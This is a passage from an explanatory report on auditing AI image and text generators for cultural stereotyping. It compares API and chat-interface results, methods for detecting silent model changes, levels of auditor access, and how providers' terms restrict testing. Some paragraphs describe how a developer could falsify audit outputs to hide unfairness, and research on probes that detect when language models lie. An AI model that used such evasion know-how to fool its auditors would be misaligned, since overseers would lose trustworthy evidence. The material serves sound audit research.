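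Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems were less accurate in the chat interface, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. Test-retest agreement, the chance that two runs of a question are both right or both wrong, was also lower in the chat interface, at 94.8 per cent compared with 96.9 per cent through the API. An auditor who uses API results to decide how many times to repeat each question may therefore choose too few repeats for the chat interface.

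Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points lower on the sycophancy test in the chat interface than through the API, while other combinations of system and benchmark showed no gap or slightly higher scores in the interface. The API and the interface also ranked the seven systems differently, with a rank correlation that averaged only 0.52 across the benchmarks.

The benchmark closest to cultural portrayal is BBQ, the forced-choice bias test mentioned earlier, from which Wang and colleagues used 200 questions. Average accuracy was 93.3 per cent through the API and 91.1 per cent in the interfaces, so the interfaces gave about a third more wrong answers (8.9 per cent instead of 6.7). For the middle column of the table, the researchers tried to imitate the product by adding publicly circulated copies of the hidden instructions to the API requests.

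| System | API | API with copied instructions | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 92.4% | 93.9% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 91.2% | 90.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | not tested | 84.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.6% | 95.3% | 93.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.1% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 94.0% | 93.0% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 94.2% | not tested | 91.3% |

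GPT 5.3 Instant was the only system that did better in the interface than through the API, and this reversed the ranking of OpenAI's two systems. Anyone who used the API scores to choose between them would have picked the one that did worse in ChatGPT.

The copied instructions narrowed the BBQ gap in four of the five systems tested, and the average across all five fell from 2.5 points to 1.4. They did not help across the nine benchmarks as a whole. Wang and colleagues report that the average size of the accuracy gap was 6.5 points without the instructions and 6.4 with them. The 45 individual results they list average 3.8 and 4.2, but the gap remained on either calculation. In one case, GPT 5.3 Instant's accuracy on a sentence-completion test fell from 88 to 63 per cent with the instructions, while ChatGPT scored 91. The copied instructions may have been incomplete or out of date, but they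 did bring test-retest agreement close to the interface's level.

The researchers also varied the API's other settings for four models on two benchmarks, including BBQ. Changing how randomly the models choose words made no significant difference to accuracy in any of eight comparisons, and changing the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in only one of eight. An auditor therefore can't count on recreating the product by adjusting the API's settings.

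Companies don't generally disclose which exact model answers in the chat window, so Wang and colleagues matched each product to an API model by published names and documentation. The match was approximate, and part of the gap may come from different models. The gap is a problem for an auditor who wants to describe the product, whatever the cause, but a company that wants to fix it needs to know the cause. The study also used only one type of subscription per company, and the gap may be larger or smaller for users with memory and search switched on.

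BBQ doesn't measure cultural portrayal. The model chooses from three answers, and only ten of the 200 questions were about nationality. The extra wrong answers weren't necessarily stereotyped, since a model is also wrong if it chooses "not enough information" when the text contains the answer. Applying these results to pictures of Egypt or stories about Finland is therefore an inference. It seems reasonable, because layers that can change a multiple-choice answer have more ways to change an open-ended description, but the size and direction of the effect are unknown.

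Other comparisons of text systems suggest that the direction of the gap between API and chat results is hard to predict. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) scored conversations for harmful and helpful behaviour. ChatGPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the chat interface, while ChatGPT-5 did somewhat worse in the chat interface. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave seven models psychological questionnaires and found less hostility through the API. The gap can also change over time, so no fixed correction could convert one kind of result into the other. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored about 75 through the API and 72 on the web. In a later round, it still scored 75 through the API but averaged 5.5 on the web.

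### What it costs to test the product itself

An auditor can test the product directly instead of inferring its behavior from the API, but this is slow. Wang and colleagues wrote software that operated a web browser, and a person had to log in to each account by hand. One interface turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, so the software avoided pasting. The researchers sent at most 150 queries every three hours to avoid overloading the services.

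At that rate, one account can send 1,200 queries a day. Running the 8,960 prompts that Urman and colleagues used would take about 7.5 days, and five runs would take more than five weeks. StereoTales collected 28,440 stories from each model, which would take nearly 24 days. These figures assume that the software runs without interruption. Image tools may have tighter limits, and a company's terms of service may forbid automated querying.

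A faster design would send the full set of prompts through the API and a random sample of them through the product. At the same rate, a sample of 400 takes eight hours. If a stereotyped feature appears in about half the images, comparing 400 images from each route gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points for the difference. That is enough to detect a gap as large as the worst ones in the Stanford study, but not one of two or three points. The sample is also too small to show much about any one country, since 400 prompts spread over 31 pairings of language and place leave about 13 for each. An auditor who finds no large gap has some evidence that the API results apply to the product. Without such a check, the auditor's claims should be limited to the API.

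### When the system changes

Even a test of the right product describes it only at the time of the test. Companies may change the software or hardware that runs a model, or modify the model to block new ways around its safeguards, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). This can happen even with the dated versions that companies often offer, which suggest that the model will stay the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also lists changes to the system prompt, as well as quantisation, which means storing the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power.

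Some providers may also serve a different model under the same name. This is a particular risk for auditors who buy access from a reseller. *KBF* (2026) tested 28 unofficial access points with questions near the limit of the advertised model's factual knowledge. Answers from seven access points were statistically inconsistent with that model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, showed how to detect a change from the outputs alone. Because answers vary from run to run, the auditor collects several answers to each of a fixed set of prompts, repeats this later, and tests whether the two batches differ by more than chance. The measure is

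D = average similarity within the old batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches.

In the simplest version, the similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions where they have the same character. Suppose two old answers match at 12 positions on average, as do two new answers, but an old and a new answer match at only 7. D is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 7) = 10. If nothing had changed, the three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero.

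To find out whether a D of 10 could be due to chance, software pools the answers, splits them at random into two new batches and recalculates D. It does this many times, for example 1,000. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits give a D of 10 or more, the auditor concludes that the system has changed.

In simulations with ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected quantisation or watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text) about three times in four, with a median power of 77 per cent. Gao and colleagues also trained a model briefly on computer code, and the test could often detect the difference in how the model continued passages from Wikipedia. An update meant to improve coding might likewise change how a system describes a Finnish lawyer, though the researchers didn't test anything of that kind.

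They then tested 31 commercial access points, run by nine providers, for Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. Eleven produced text significantly different from that of the original models. Each test cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, a provider whose services passed every test. The paper discloses his role and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

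*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) is more sceptical. In its experiments the test seldom detected quantisation in smaller models, so passing it doesn't prove that the system is the same. The test could also raise a false alarm when two providers ran the same model with different software. Such an alarm may still be useful to an auditor of cultural portrayal, because the outputs differ whatever the reason.

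Later methods are more sensitive or more specialised. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses the word probabilities that some APIs return, a form of grey-box access, and can detect a single step of additional training. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. It looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to give, so that ordinary changes of settings don't trigger it. According to *DiFR* (2025), another test ranks each answer against about 100 answers from a copy of the model on the auditor's own computer, so it can't be used on closed products such as ChatGPT.

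Gao and colleagues left image generators to future work. Their formula can use other measures of similarity, so an auditor could try it with image embeddings. In *FARE*, Yao and Juarez (2026) train a detector on the faint traces that a generator leaves in its pixels, so it can test a single image. By default it needs 100,000 images for training and 10,000 more to set the alarm threshold, and the company must supply the genuine model while the auditor collects them. Few outside auditors could meet these conditions. The detector also treats any undeclared change in processing as a violation, so it might flag an app merely for compressing its pictures differently.

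These tests are best used as a cheap way to decide when to repeat the full audit, since none of them shows whether the portrayal of a culture has improved or worsened.

Auditors cannot repeat an API test once the company retires the model. OpenAI normally promises at least three months' notice for image models, compared with at least six months for its generally available models. It plans to shut down the image model gpt-image-2 on 10 February 2027, less than ten months after the date in that version's name. Research often takes longer than that. Urman and colleagues published their DALL-E 3 results about 20 months after collecting them, and four months after OpenAI removed the model from the API. According to Notebookcheck, ChatGPT users could still use DALL-E until 30 August, more than three months after auditors could no longer test it through the API.

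### What to record

After a system's retirement, the auditor's own records may be the only evidence left. To let others check a finding, they should include:

- the exact prompts in every language, and who translated them
- the route (official API, reseller, website or app), the subscription, the account settings and the country from which the auditor connected
- the model's full name, and whether it is a dated version or a general name that the company can later attach to another model, such as gpt-5.3-chat-latest
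- the date and time of every request, and all settings and instructions the auditor added
- everything the system returned, including original image files, rewritten prompts, refusals and error messages, and the number of attempts
- the scoring software and its version, the instructions to any AI judge, and each human rater's individual scores.

*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a paper from another field, is a good example of how to report what was tested. It used a general model name, claude-opus-5-5, so it states that its results apply to the model available under that name on 2 November 2026. It also lists what the interface added to each session, such as the date and the account's e-mail address.

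Recording the model with every result also helps readers interpret a trend. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked how often AI systems flagged Wikipedia pages as objectionable. One of its series used GPT-4.1 in July 2025 and GPT-5 from August, so a jump between those months could reflect the new model. Each entry also links to the exact version of the page, so readers can check whether the article itself had changed.

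Wang and colleagues saved the complete web page for every answer and extracted the text afterwards, so anyone who finds a mistake in the extraction can correct it without questioning the systems again. Saving a reference batch of answers at the start of an audit also helps to detect later changes, because nobody can collect old answers later. For text, a batch of 250 answers would match the size of the simulations by Gao and colleagues.

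Urman and colleagues released their prompts, the rewritten prompts and their code, but withheld the images to avoid spreading stereotypes. Other researchers can therefore recheck the analysis of the rewriting, but they can't regenerate the DALL-E 3 images to score them with a better method. An archive open to researchers on request would preserve the images without making them public.

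## What each level of access allows an auditor to prove

A careful record of prompts and outputs is good evidence of what a system produced. It is much weaker evidence that the training data caused any stereotypes in those outputs, that users see such stereotypes every day, or that the company knew about them and did nothing. People often want to draw these conclusions, but collecting more outputs isn't enough to support them, because each needs another kind of evidence.

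### Matching the claim to the evidence

Black-box testing can prove that a generator puts pyramids in its Egyptian scenes whatever the subject, as long as the auditor limits the claim to the prompts, system and dates tested.

An auditor who sees only a system's outputs usually can't show why they contain pyramids. Urman and colleagues could isolate the effect of prompt rewriting only because an API returned the rewritten prompts.

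How often users see stereotypical pyramids depends on their prompts. Suppose a generator puts pyramids in 60 per cent of its images for bare prompts such as "a man in Egypt" and in 10 per cent for detailed ones. If a fifth of users' prompts are bare, pyramids appear in 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20 per cent of the images users see. If seven tenths are bare, the figure is 45 per cent. An auditor can measure the rate for each kind of prompt from outside, but needs the company's logs to find out what share of prompts are bare.

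Most evidence of what the company knew is also internal, in test results and staff messages. Public documents occasionally help. OpenAI's 2023 warning about biased rewriting shows that the company knew of the general risk, but not whether anyone there had noticed the koalas in Australian politics.

The table compares these claims with the four levels of access. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, grey-box access includes black-box access, and white-box access includes both. Outside-the-box access is separate, so the last column assumes that the auditor has no other access.

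| Claim | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system stereotypes a culture under stated prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the company tested for it |
| A particular component adds the stereotype | Rarely | Sometimes, if the system returns intermediate text | Yes, for components the auditor can run separately | Clues from design documents |
| The training data caused it | No | No | Not alone | Strong clues, but proof needs an experiment |
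| Users see it often | No | No | No | Yes, with usage logs |
| The company knew | No | No | No | Yes, with internal tests and messages |

Even a company's own staff lack a full view of how its system behaves. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that doesn't appear in controlled tests. Auditors also have to turn their access into evidence a reader can check. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) treats this as a separate problem and asks whether auditors can present internal information so that others can cite and verify it. A chart of neuron activity that nobody else can reproduce may persuade a sceptic less than 50 pictures would.

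### The dispute over black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they find mainly the failures they thought to look for. They can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test can correct the answers it covers and leave the underlying flaw in place. When auditors do find a fault, they can learn little from the outputs about how to fix it, beyond training the model on the examples that failed.

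With white-box access, auditors can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that cause failures. They can also train the model a little further to see whether behaviour the company suppressed comes back.

A model's internal activity can even provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot has to collect conversations and look for signs of pandering. With access to the model's internal activity, the auditor can train a classifier to predict from it whether the user has claimed to be liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to that information. An auditor could run the same test for a user's nationality.

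Outside-the-box information helps auditors decide what to test. For example, if auditors learn that the people who rated outputs during training were unrepresentative, they know which biases to look for first. Casper and colleagues also warn that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it gives the public unjustified confidence in a system.

Cen and Alur compare four kinds of access to find which one an audit needs most: the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its structure without the numbers it learned) and the trained model. An auditor can establish how the system behaves only with access to the trained model. The same data can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, because the result also depends on the structure, the settings and the learning method. An auditor who had every training image but not the model therefore couldn't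 tell whether the model draws pyramids.

Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access, the weakest form of access to the trained model. It exposes few trade secrets, and auditors can use the same test on differently built systems. They can also test situations that haven't yet arisen and repeat tests at little cost.

Cen and Alur go too far when they write that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. Wang and colleagues' comparison of APIs with chat interfaces, described earlier, contradicts this, and Cen and Alur themselves list protection against manipulation as a problem for future work.

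The two papers have more in common than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or show whether it followed good practice, and they cite Casper and colleagues on the value of deeper access for finding remedies. Casper and colleagues would still query the system, since white-box access includes this. Both teams also value training data as a source of clues.

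Casper and colleagues disagree with Cen and Alur about how much access beyond the minimum auditors should normally get. Casper and colleagues want white-box and outside-the-box access wherever the stakes call for close scrutiny. Cen and Alur think access to the entire development process is often unnecessary, partly because an audit that has to work on many systems can't be tailored to the details of each. They also give more weight to the risk of exposing secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their analyses through a restricted interface, or on the company's premises, without taking a copy of the model.

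The two sides disagree partly because they have different faults in mind. Many of Casper and colleagues' examples are rare failures, such as a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Cen and Alur's main example is a New York City law on bias in hiring software, where the question is how often the software selects people from different groups.

Cultural stereotypes are usually common enough for an auditor to detect in a small sample. If a generator puts pyramids in half of its Egyptian scenes, a few dozen images are enough to show the pattern. But if it produces a grotesque image of some group once in 100,000 requests, an auditor who collects 1,000 images has only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing one. Black-box access is therefore often enough to describe how a system usually portrays a culture. The case for deeper access is strongest when auditors are looking for rare failures, the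 causes of failures or ways to fix them.

### When is a gap large enough to count?

Cen and Alur express an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure for deciding whether evidence is strong enough to abandon a starting assumption. They call the system f and write g(f) for the amount by which it exceeds some limit. The system complies if

g(f) ≤ 0.

For a gap between two groups, g(f) = |p₁ − p₂| − η, where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' true rates and η is the largest gap the auditor will tolerate.

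Take an invented case with a tolerated gap of 10 percentage points. The auditor generates 200 images for each of two countries, and finds a stereotype in 34 per cent of the images for one and 18 per cent for the other. The gap is 16 points, which exceeds the limit by 6. Whether that excess could be due to chance depends on the standard error of the gap, which is

√(0.34 × 0.66/200 + 0.18 × 0.82/200) ≈ 0.043.

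Dividing the excess by the standard error gives z = 0.06 ÷ 0.043 ≈ 1.4.

An auditor who presumes that the system complies needs a z above 1.645 to overturn that presumption at the 5 per cent level, while one who presumes that it does not comply needs a z below −1.645. The z from these 400 images lies between the two thresholds, so neither presumption is overturned, and the system is judged compliant under the first rule and non-compliant under the second.

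With 600 images per country and the same percentages, the standard error falls to about 0.025 and z rises to about 2.4, so the auditor can now reject the presumption of compliance.

Cen and Alur emphasise that a test can reject its starting assumption but can't confirm it. After the first test, the company could truthfully say that the auditor had failed to prove a violation, but not that the test had shown its system to comply. The auditor was also quite likely to fail even if the system was in violation. If the true rates are 34 and 18 per cent, an auditor with 200 images per country will detect the violation only about 40 per cent of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time takes about 640 images per country.

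The auditor can still use those 200 images to support a more modest claim. With a tolerated gap of zero, z is about 3.7, so the auditor can say with confidence that the system treats the countries differently. With a tolerance of 5 points, z would be about 2.6 and the system would fail. The verdict depends on the tolerance the auditor chooses. The calculation also assumes that the images are independent, which is reasonable only if they come from many different prompts.

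When evidence is scarce, the auditors' presumption determines who benefits. If they presume compliance, a company with an unfair system gains by limiting their queries. In the hypothetical case, a cap of 200 images per country would have protected the company.

If auditors presume non-compliance, a company with a fair system has a reason to help them. Suppose the observed rates are 20 and 18 per cent, well within the tolerance. With 50 images per country, z is about −1.0, which is not enough to clear the system, but with 200 it is about −2.0, which is. The drawback is that every system counts as faulty until someone pays for enough testing, which is hardest on small developers.

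The rules for New York's hiring law require enough historical data for a "statistically significant" bias audit, but don't specify which assumption the data should be able to overturn. Cen and Alur point out that if the assumption is compliance, employers do best by releasing as little data as possible. Independent cultural audits generally also presume fair treatment and report a bias only when the evidence is strong enough to reject that presumption, so a company loses little by refusing researchers further access.

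### More queries or deeper access?

An auditor who can't get deeper access might make up for it with more testing. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures when this works. The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model a probe could see, how many queries it could use, and how large it was, which represented the auditor's computing power.

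In the first task, the probes estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, which can be at most 1. Increasing the number of queries, from as few as 4 to as many as 100, reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because an auditor can calculate the gap from the model's outputs alone, and so mainly needs more of them.

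The second task was to detect manipulated evidence. A simulated developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the probe had to identify these false answers. Goyal and colleagues measured success with AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

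Probes given only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries. Access to the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average. The internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06 and the layer nearest the input 0.05, while the layer between them added almost nothing. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data improved the results little.

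How much access an auditor needs also depends on how careful the deceiver is. The simulated developer chose substitute answers with confidence similar to that of the real ones. When the researchers left out this precaution, the raw score alone gave near-perfect detection.

A third task, run on four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, was to detect whether a reply was a lie. Probes without access to the internal layers reached 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts. Probes with access to one layer reached 0.92 with only 100, so thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing access. With full access and all the data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds.

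A stereotype rate is also an average over outputs, so the first result suggests that cultural auditors with a limited budget should usually spend it on more prompts before they seek access to a model's internals. The numbers don't apply to cultural audits, because the fairness test used 1,650 small classifiers, trained on synthetic data with five input values each, and none of them generated text or images. Their predictions needed no interpretation, whereas someone has to judge whether an image is stereotyped, and extra images don't remove a judge's bias. The probes had also learned from 1,155 classifiers whose true gaps the researchers knew, and no auditor has a collection of image generators with known rates of stereotyping.

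### If the company alters the evidence

The compliance test assumes that the outputs are genuine, but a company could hide a violation by changing very few of them. In the invented case, the stereotype appeared in 68 of 200 images for one country and 36 of 200 for the other. Replacing 12 of the 68 with images that lack the stereotype would reduce the gap from 16 percentage points to the tolerated 10. Those 12 images are 3 per cent of the total.

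*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) analyses this problem for classifiers. The number of answers a company has to change grows in proportion to the unfairness it wants to hide and to the size of the smallest group in the sample. An auditor who collects few outputs for one group therefore makes manipulation easier.

The chance of catching replaced images depends on how many images the auditor can verify independently. If the auditor could check whether individual images were genuine, checking 10 of the 400 at random would expose at least one of the 12 replacements about 27 per cent of the time, and checking 50 would do so about 80 per cent of the time. With a closed image generator, though, the auditor has no trusted copy to check against.

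The company would also have to recognise the audit to cheat in this way. A published list of prompts or an account that sends thousands of requests in the same form makes that easier. Auditors can keep some prompts private until they finish and send others from ordinary accounts. None of this is evidence that any maker of image generators has done this kind of cheating.

Deeper access lets an auditor detect some kinds of manipulation but not others. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) distinguishes "hard" manipulation, in which a developer edits a model's parameters, from "soft" manipulation, in which it trains many models and presents the one that looks best. Queries alone don't reveal edited parameters, but an auditor with both the training data and the code can find the edit. Soft manipulation is harder to detect because the chosen model does result from the stated code and data, so retraining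 it reveals nothing wrong. The paper proposes that the developer register in advance how it will choose a model, so that auditors with the code and data can check whether it kept to the plan.

The makers of an image generator could similarly try 20 sets of instructions for rewriting prompts and publish scores only for the set that did best on a public list of prompts. Every image would be genuine, but the scores would still overstate how well the system performs.

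Some cryptographic methods offer another defence because they can prove that a company's answers in an audit are faithful. However, they work only if the company cooperates, and *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes them as intrusive, technically restrictive and not yet adopted.

### What open models and data reveal

Researchers don't need a company's permission for deeper access when the developer has published the model or its data. *Where Culture Fades* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) used two open image models that accept prompts in several languages. It examined why a prompt such as "a traditional building" often produces a generic or English-looking image, whatever language the prompt is in. The models might lack information about buildings in other cultures, or they might contain it but not use it.

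Auditors could find part of the answer without seeing inside the models. When the prompt named a cultural style, such as "an Italian architecture", the images became much more recognisable, so the models had some of the knowledge. To find where one model kept it, the researchers looked for internal units ("neurons") that responded strongly to cultural wording but not to the plain noun, then switched them off. The share of images that AI judges matched to the right one of 15 languages or regions fell from 35.6 to 7.7 per cent, close to guessing. Switching off the same number of units at random lowered it only to 33.0 per cent.

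This is evidence about cause that no black-box test could supply, and it suggests strengthening those units as a repair. But the score is higher for images whose culture a judge can identify at a glance, and stereotyped images are easy to identify. Shi and colleagues intended to exclude stereotypes from their benchmark's examples, but the score doesn't penalise them. Strengthening the units might therefore replace a generic default with a stereotyped one.

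Open training data also lets auditors test the data itself. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used software to label the perceived gender and race of nearly 200 million people detected in a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. Men and people labelled Black or Middle Eastern were linked with crime and negative content more often than expected.

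The researchers then compared the data with models trained on it. How often men and women appeared alongside particular words in the data predicted 60 to 70 per cent of the models' gender bias. The data therefore explains much of this bias, as Casper and colleagues would expect, but a large part remains unexplained, which fits Cen and Alur's warning that data alone can't establish what a model does. The result is a correlation and covers only gender. The race labels are less certain, since even two human annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.65).

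Developers usually filter images before training a model on them, and the filter may favour some cultures over others. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audits one such filter, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores images for how attractive people would find them, nominally from 1 to 10. LAION, a non-profit, used it to select about 1.2 billion images from a collection of more than 5 billion, and Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on the selection. Researchers also use the program to grade generated images, so its scores can influence both what a model learns and how people judge the results.

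Taylor and colleagues ran the program on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, a common threshold for high quality, including 60 Japanese woodblock prints and 72 oil paintings. None of the 13,054 images of Islamic art or the 6,191 images of art from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania reached the threshold.

The researchers conclude that the program favours Western and Japanese art. The museum's departments differ in the kind of object they hold as well as in culture, so their scores don't fully support that conclusion. Greek and Roman art, central to the Western tradition, had the lowest median score, and no image of medieval art or of arms and armour reached 6.5 either. Much of the pattern could come from the program scoring flat, realistic pictures above objects, as Taylor and colleagues partly acknowledge. Comparing paintings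 only with paintings, for example Persian miniatures with European portraits, would help separate the two explanations.

Within painting, the scores clearly favor realism. In a second collection, mostly modern Western art, 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a painter of Paris street scenes, scored at least 6.5, compared with only one of 762 works by Picasso. A filter that favors realism can disadvantage any culture whose art is less realistic, even if nobody intended it to.

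The program also scored pictures of people unevenly. Among the images LAION had selected, those whose captions mentioned women were more likely than chance to score at least 6.5, while those whose captions mentioned men, gay people, Jews or Muslims were less likely to. Images of Asian and African people seemed to reach 6.5 more often than images of Europeans, but captions are an imperfect guide to content, and this may be because they seldom mention that someone is white.

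Scores alone couldn't explain where this taste came from, so Taylor and colleagues traced the program's history through code, datasets, a blog post and an unlisted video that they found through LAION's public chat server. The program had learned from three sets of rated images:

- 255,530 photographs from an English-language photography contest website, with ratings by its members
- 146,372 AI-generated images, rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, of whom the 50 most active supplied 87 per cent of the ratings
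- 26,730 images of logos, rated by 18 volunteers.

Most images in the two smaller sets had a single rating. According to the documentation for the AI-generated set, the raters were largely Western and their preferences were not universal. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the program alone. He said in the video that he chose its design by looking at the results and combined the three sets according to his own "subjective taste". He also invited others to improve on it.

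Much of this audit was black-box testing, in which the researchers fed pictures to the filter and recorded its scores. They could do this because LAION had published the filter as a separate component, and they could explain the scores because the ratings used to train it were also public. The audit doesn't measure how much the filter changed the images Stable Diffusion generates. That would require training one model on the filtered images and another on an unfiltered selection of the same size.

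Nobody outside the companies can repeat the exercise on most current image generators. In its description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, Stability AI says only that the training material included "filtered publicly available data". An auditor can count the sunsets in the pictures the model generates, but can't find out from that description which filter selected the training images or whose ratings trained the filter.

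## The rules and company decisions that grant or withhold access

Auditors of a closed system can work only with what the company shows them, and the company can show less at any time. Urman and colleagues planned to include the image generator of xAI (now SpaceXSI) in their audit of prompt rewriting. Around March 2026, before they collected any data from it, xAI's API stopped returning the rewritten prompts. The system still rewrote users' requests, but the field for the new text in each reply was always empty.

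Urman and colleagues left xAI's system out, so all three systems in the audit come from OpenAI or Google. They list this as a limitation, because another company's rewriter might behave differently. They report no explanation from xAI.

A change like this probably wouldn't break any promise today, because SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for business customers say the company supplies its products according to its "then-current technical documentation", which it can update. The same thing could happen elsewhere. OpenAI documents the equivalent field in its image API only for DALL-E 3, which it has retired. Auditors who want the rewrites behind OpenAI's newer images have to use the separate image tool mentioned earlier, for as long as it returns them.

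### Price, location and usage limits

An outside auditor without a special arrangement pays for images like any other customer. According to xAI's *Image & Video Overview*, an image cost $0.04 in November 2026. At that price, generating one image for each of the 8,960 prompts that Urman and colleagues used would cost about $358, and generating five for each would cost about $1,792. A funded university group can usually afford this, but Urman and colleagues generated only one image per prompt with Imagen and GPT-Image to stay within their budget. They had up to five per prompt from DALL-E 3, but used only the first in most of their analyses so that the three systems were comparable. The published comparison therefore can't show how much a rewrite varies when a user repeats the same request.

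Access also depends on location. SpaceXSI's business terms forbid customers to make its services available to anyone in a country under comprehensive American sanctions, so people there can't run the prompts themselves, even in an audit of how the system portrays their own country. An auditor elsewhere could generate the images and ask for their opinion, but the people consulted couldn't follow up a strange result with a new prompt, which is often how people who know a culture find out what is wrong.

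Usage limits restrict how auditors organise their work. A mid-2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement forbids customers from bypassing these limits, or from buying, selling or transferring API keys. Auditors sometimes want to spread their prompts over several accounts so that the company can't recognise the test, and they would need to read this clause carefully first.

### What the contracts forbid

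SpaceXSI (2026) prohibits several things that auditors might want to do. Under its acceptable use policy of 14 August, users may not:

- use bots or other unauthorised automated means to access the service
- jailbreak the system (trick it into ignoring its safeguards) or use "adversarial prompting"
- scrape or harvest inputs or outputs
- circumvent safeguards, unless they belong to an official "Red Team" of invited testers or have the company's written consent.

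The policy doesn't define adversarial prompting, but a prompt like "a lawyer in Finland" presumably doesn't qualify. APIs are meant for software, so a script that sends such prompts through the API is presumably authorised too. It is less clear whether saving thousands of the answers for study counts as harvesting.

Automated testing of a chat window best shows what most people see, but it is also the auditing method most likely to breach a contract. OpenAI's *Education Terms* forbid users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". Without the company's permission, this seems to rule out the kind of browser software that the Stanford researchers used to compare chat products with APIs.

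In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025 and found large differences in strictness and detail. Anthropic's terms were the most extensive. Google's were harder to piece together because the researchers found only a general policy on generative AI and no clearly labelled policy for Gemini. Companies also revise their terms at irregular intervals, so the rules can change during a long audit.

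All five companies prohibited users from inciting hatred. This rule is reasonable, but an auditor testing whether a generator will draw a demeaning caricature has to request one, and the company's filters receive the same words they would from someone who meant to incite hatred. Davidson and colleagues call such cases "regulatory gray areas", where researchers have to guess whether the company would accept their reading of the terms.

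A provider's terms may also limit what auditors can publish. An earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service* barred customers from using tools to "benchmark any Services". The general restrictions in the October 2026 version no longer mention benchmarks, but the contract treats "performance information relating to the Services" as SpaceXSI's confidential information. Customers own the images they generate, so an auditor could publish those images more safely than findings about them, such as the finding that 60 per cent of pictures of Egypt contain pyramids.

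The auditor would have a decent defence. The contract defines confidential information as something one side discloses to the other, and SpaceXSI never disclosed the 60 per cent figure, which the auditor got by counting the pyramids. The contract also makes an exception for information that the customer develops independently. But it sends disputes to a Texas court, and a small research group may prefer to drop the finding because it might have to defend it there.

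The financial risks are also unequal. In most disputes, the contract limits each side's liability to the customer's fees for the previous 12 months. If an auditor had spent $358, the company would owe at most that amount. The cap doesn't limit what the auditor could owe for breaking the acceptable use policy.

Companies seldom need to sue, because they control auditors' accounts. SpaceXSI can end any business customer's contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. If it suspects a breach of its rules, it can also slow down or block particular prompts and outputs without notice. An auditor may not realise this has happened. If the company starts blocking an account after hundreds of prompts about religion, the auditor will record refusals that ordinary users never get, and may mistake them for the system's treatment of a culture. Repeating some of the refused prompts from a new account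 would expose the error, if the terms allow a second account.

Users have often had little information about how companies enforce these rules. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that in 2023 only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. These practices may have improved since then.

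### Safe harbours and flaw reports

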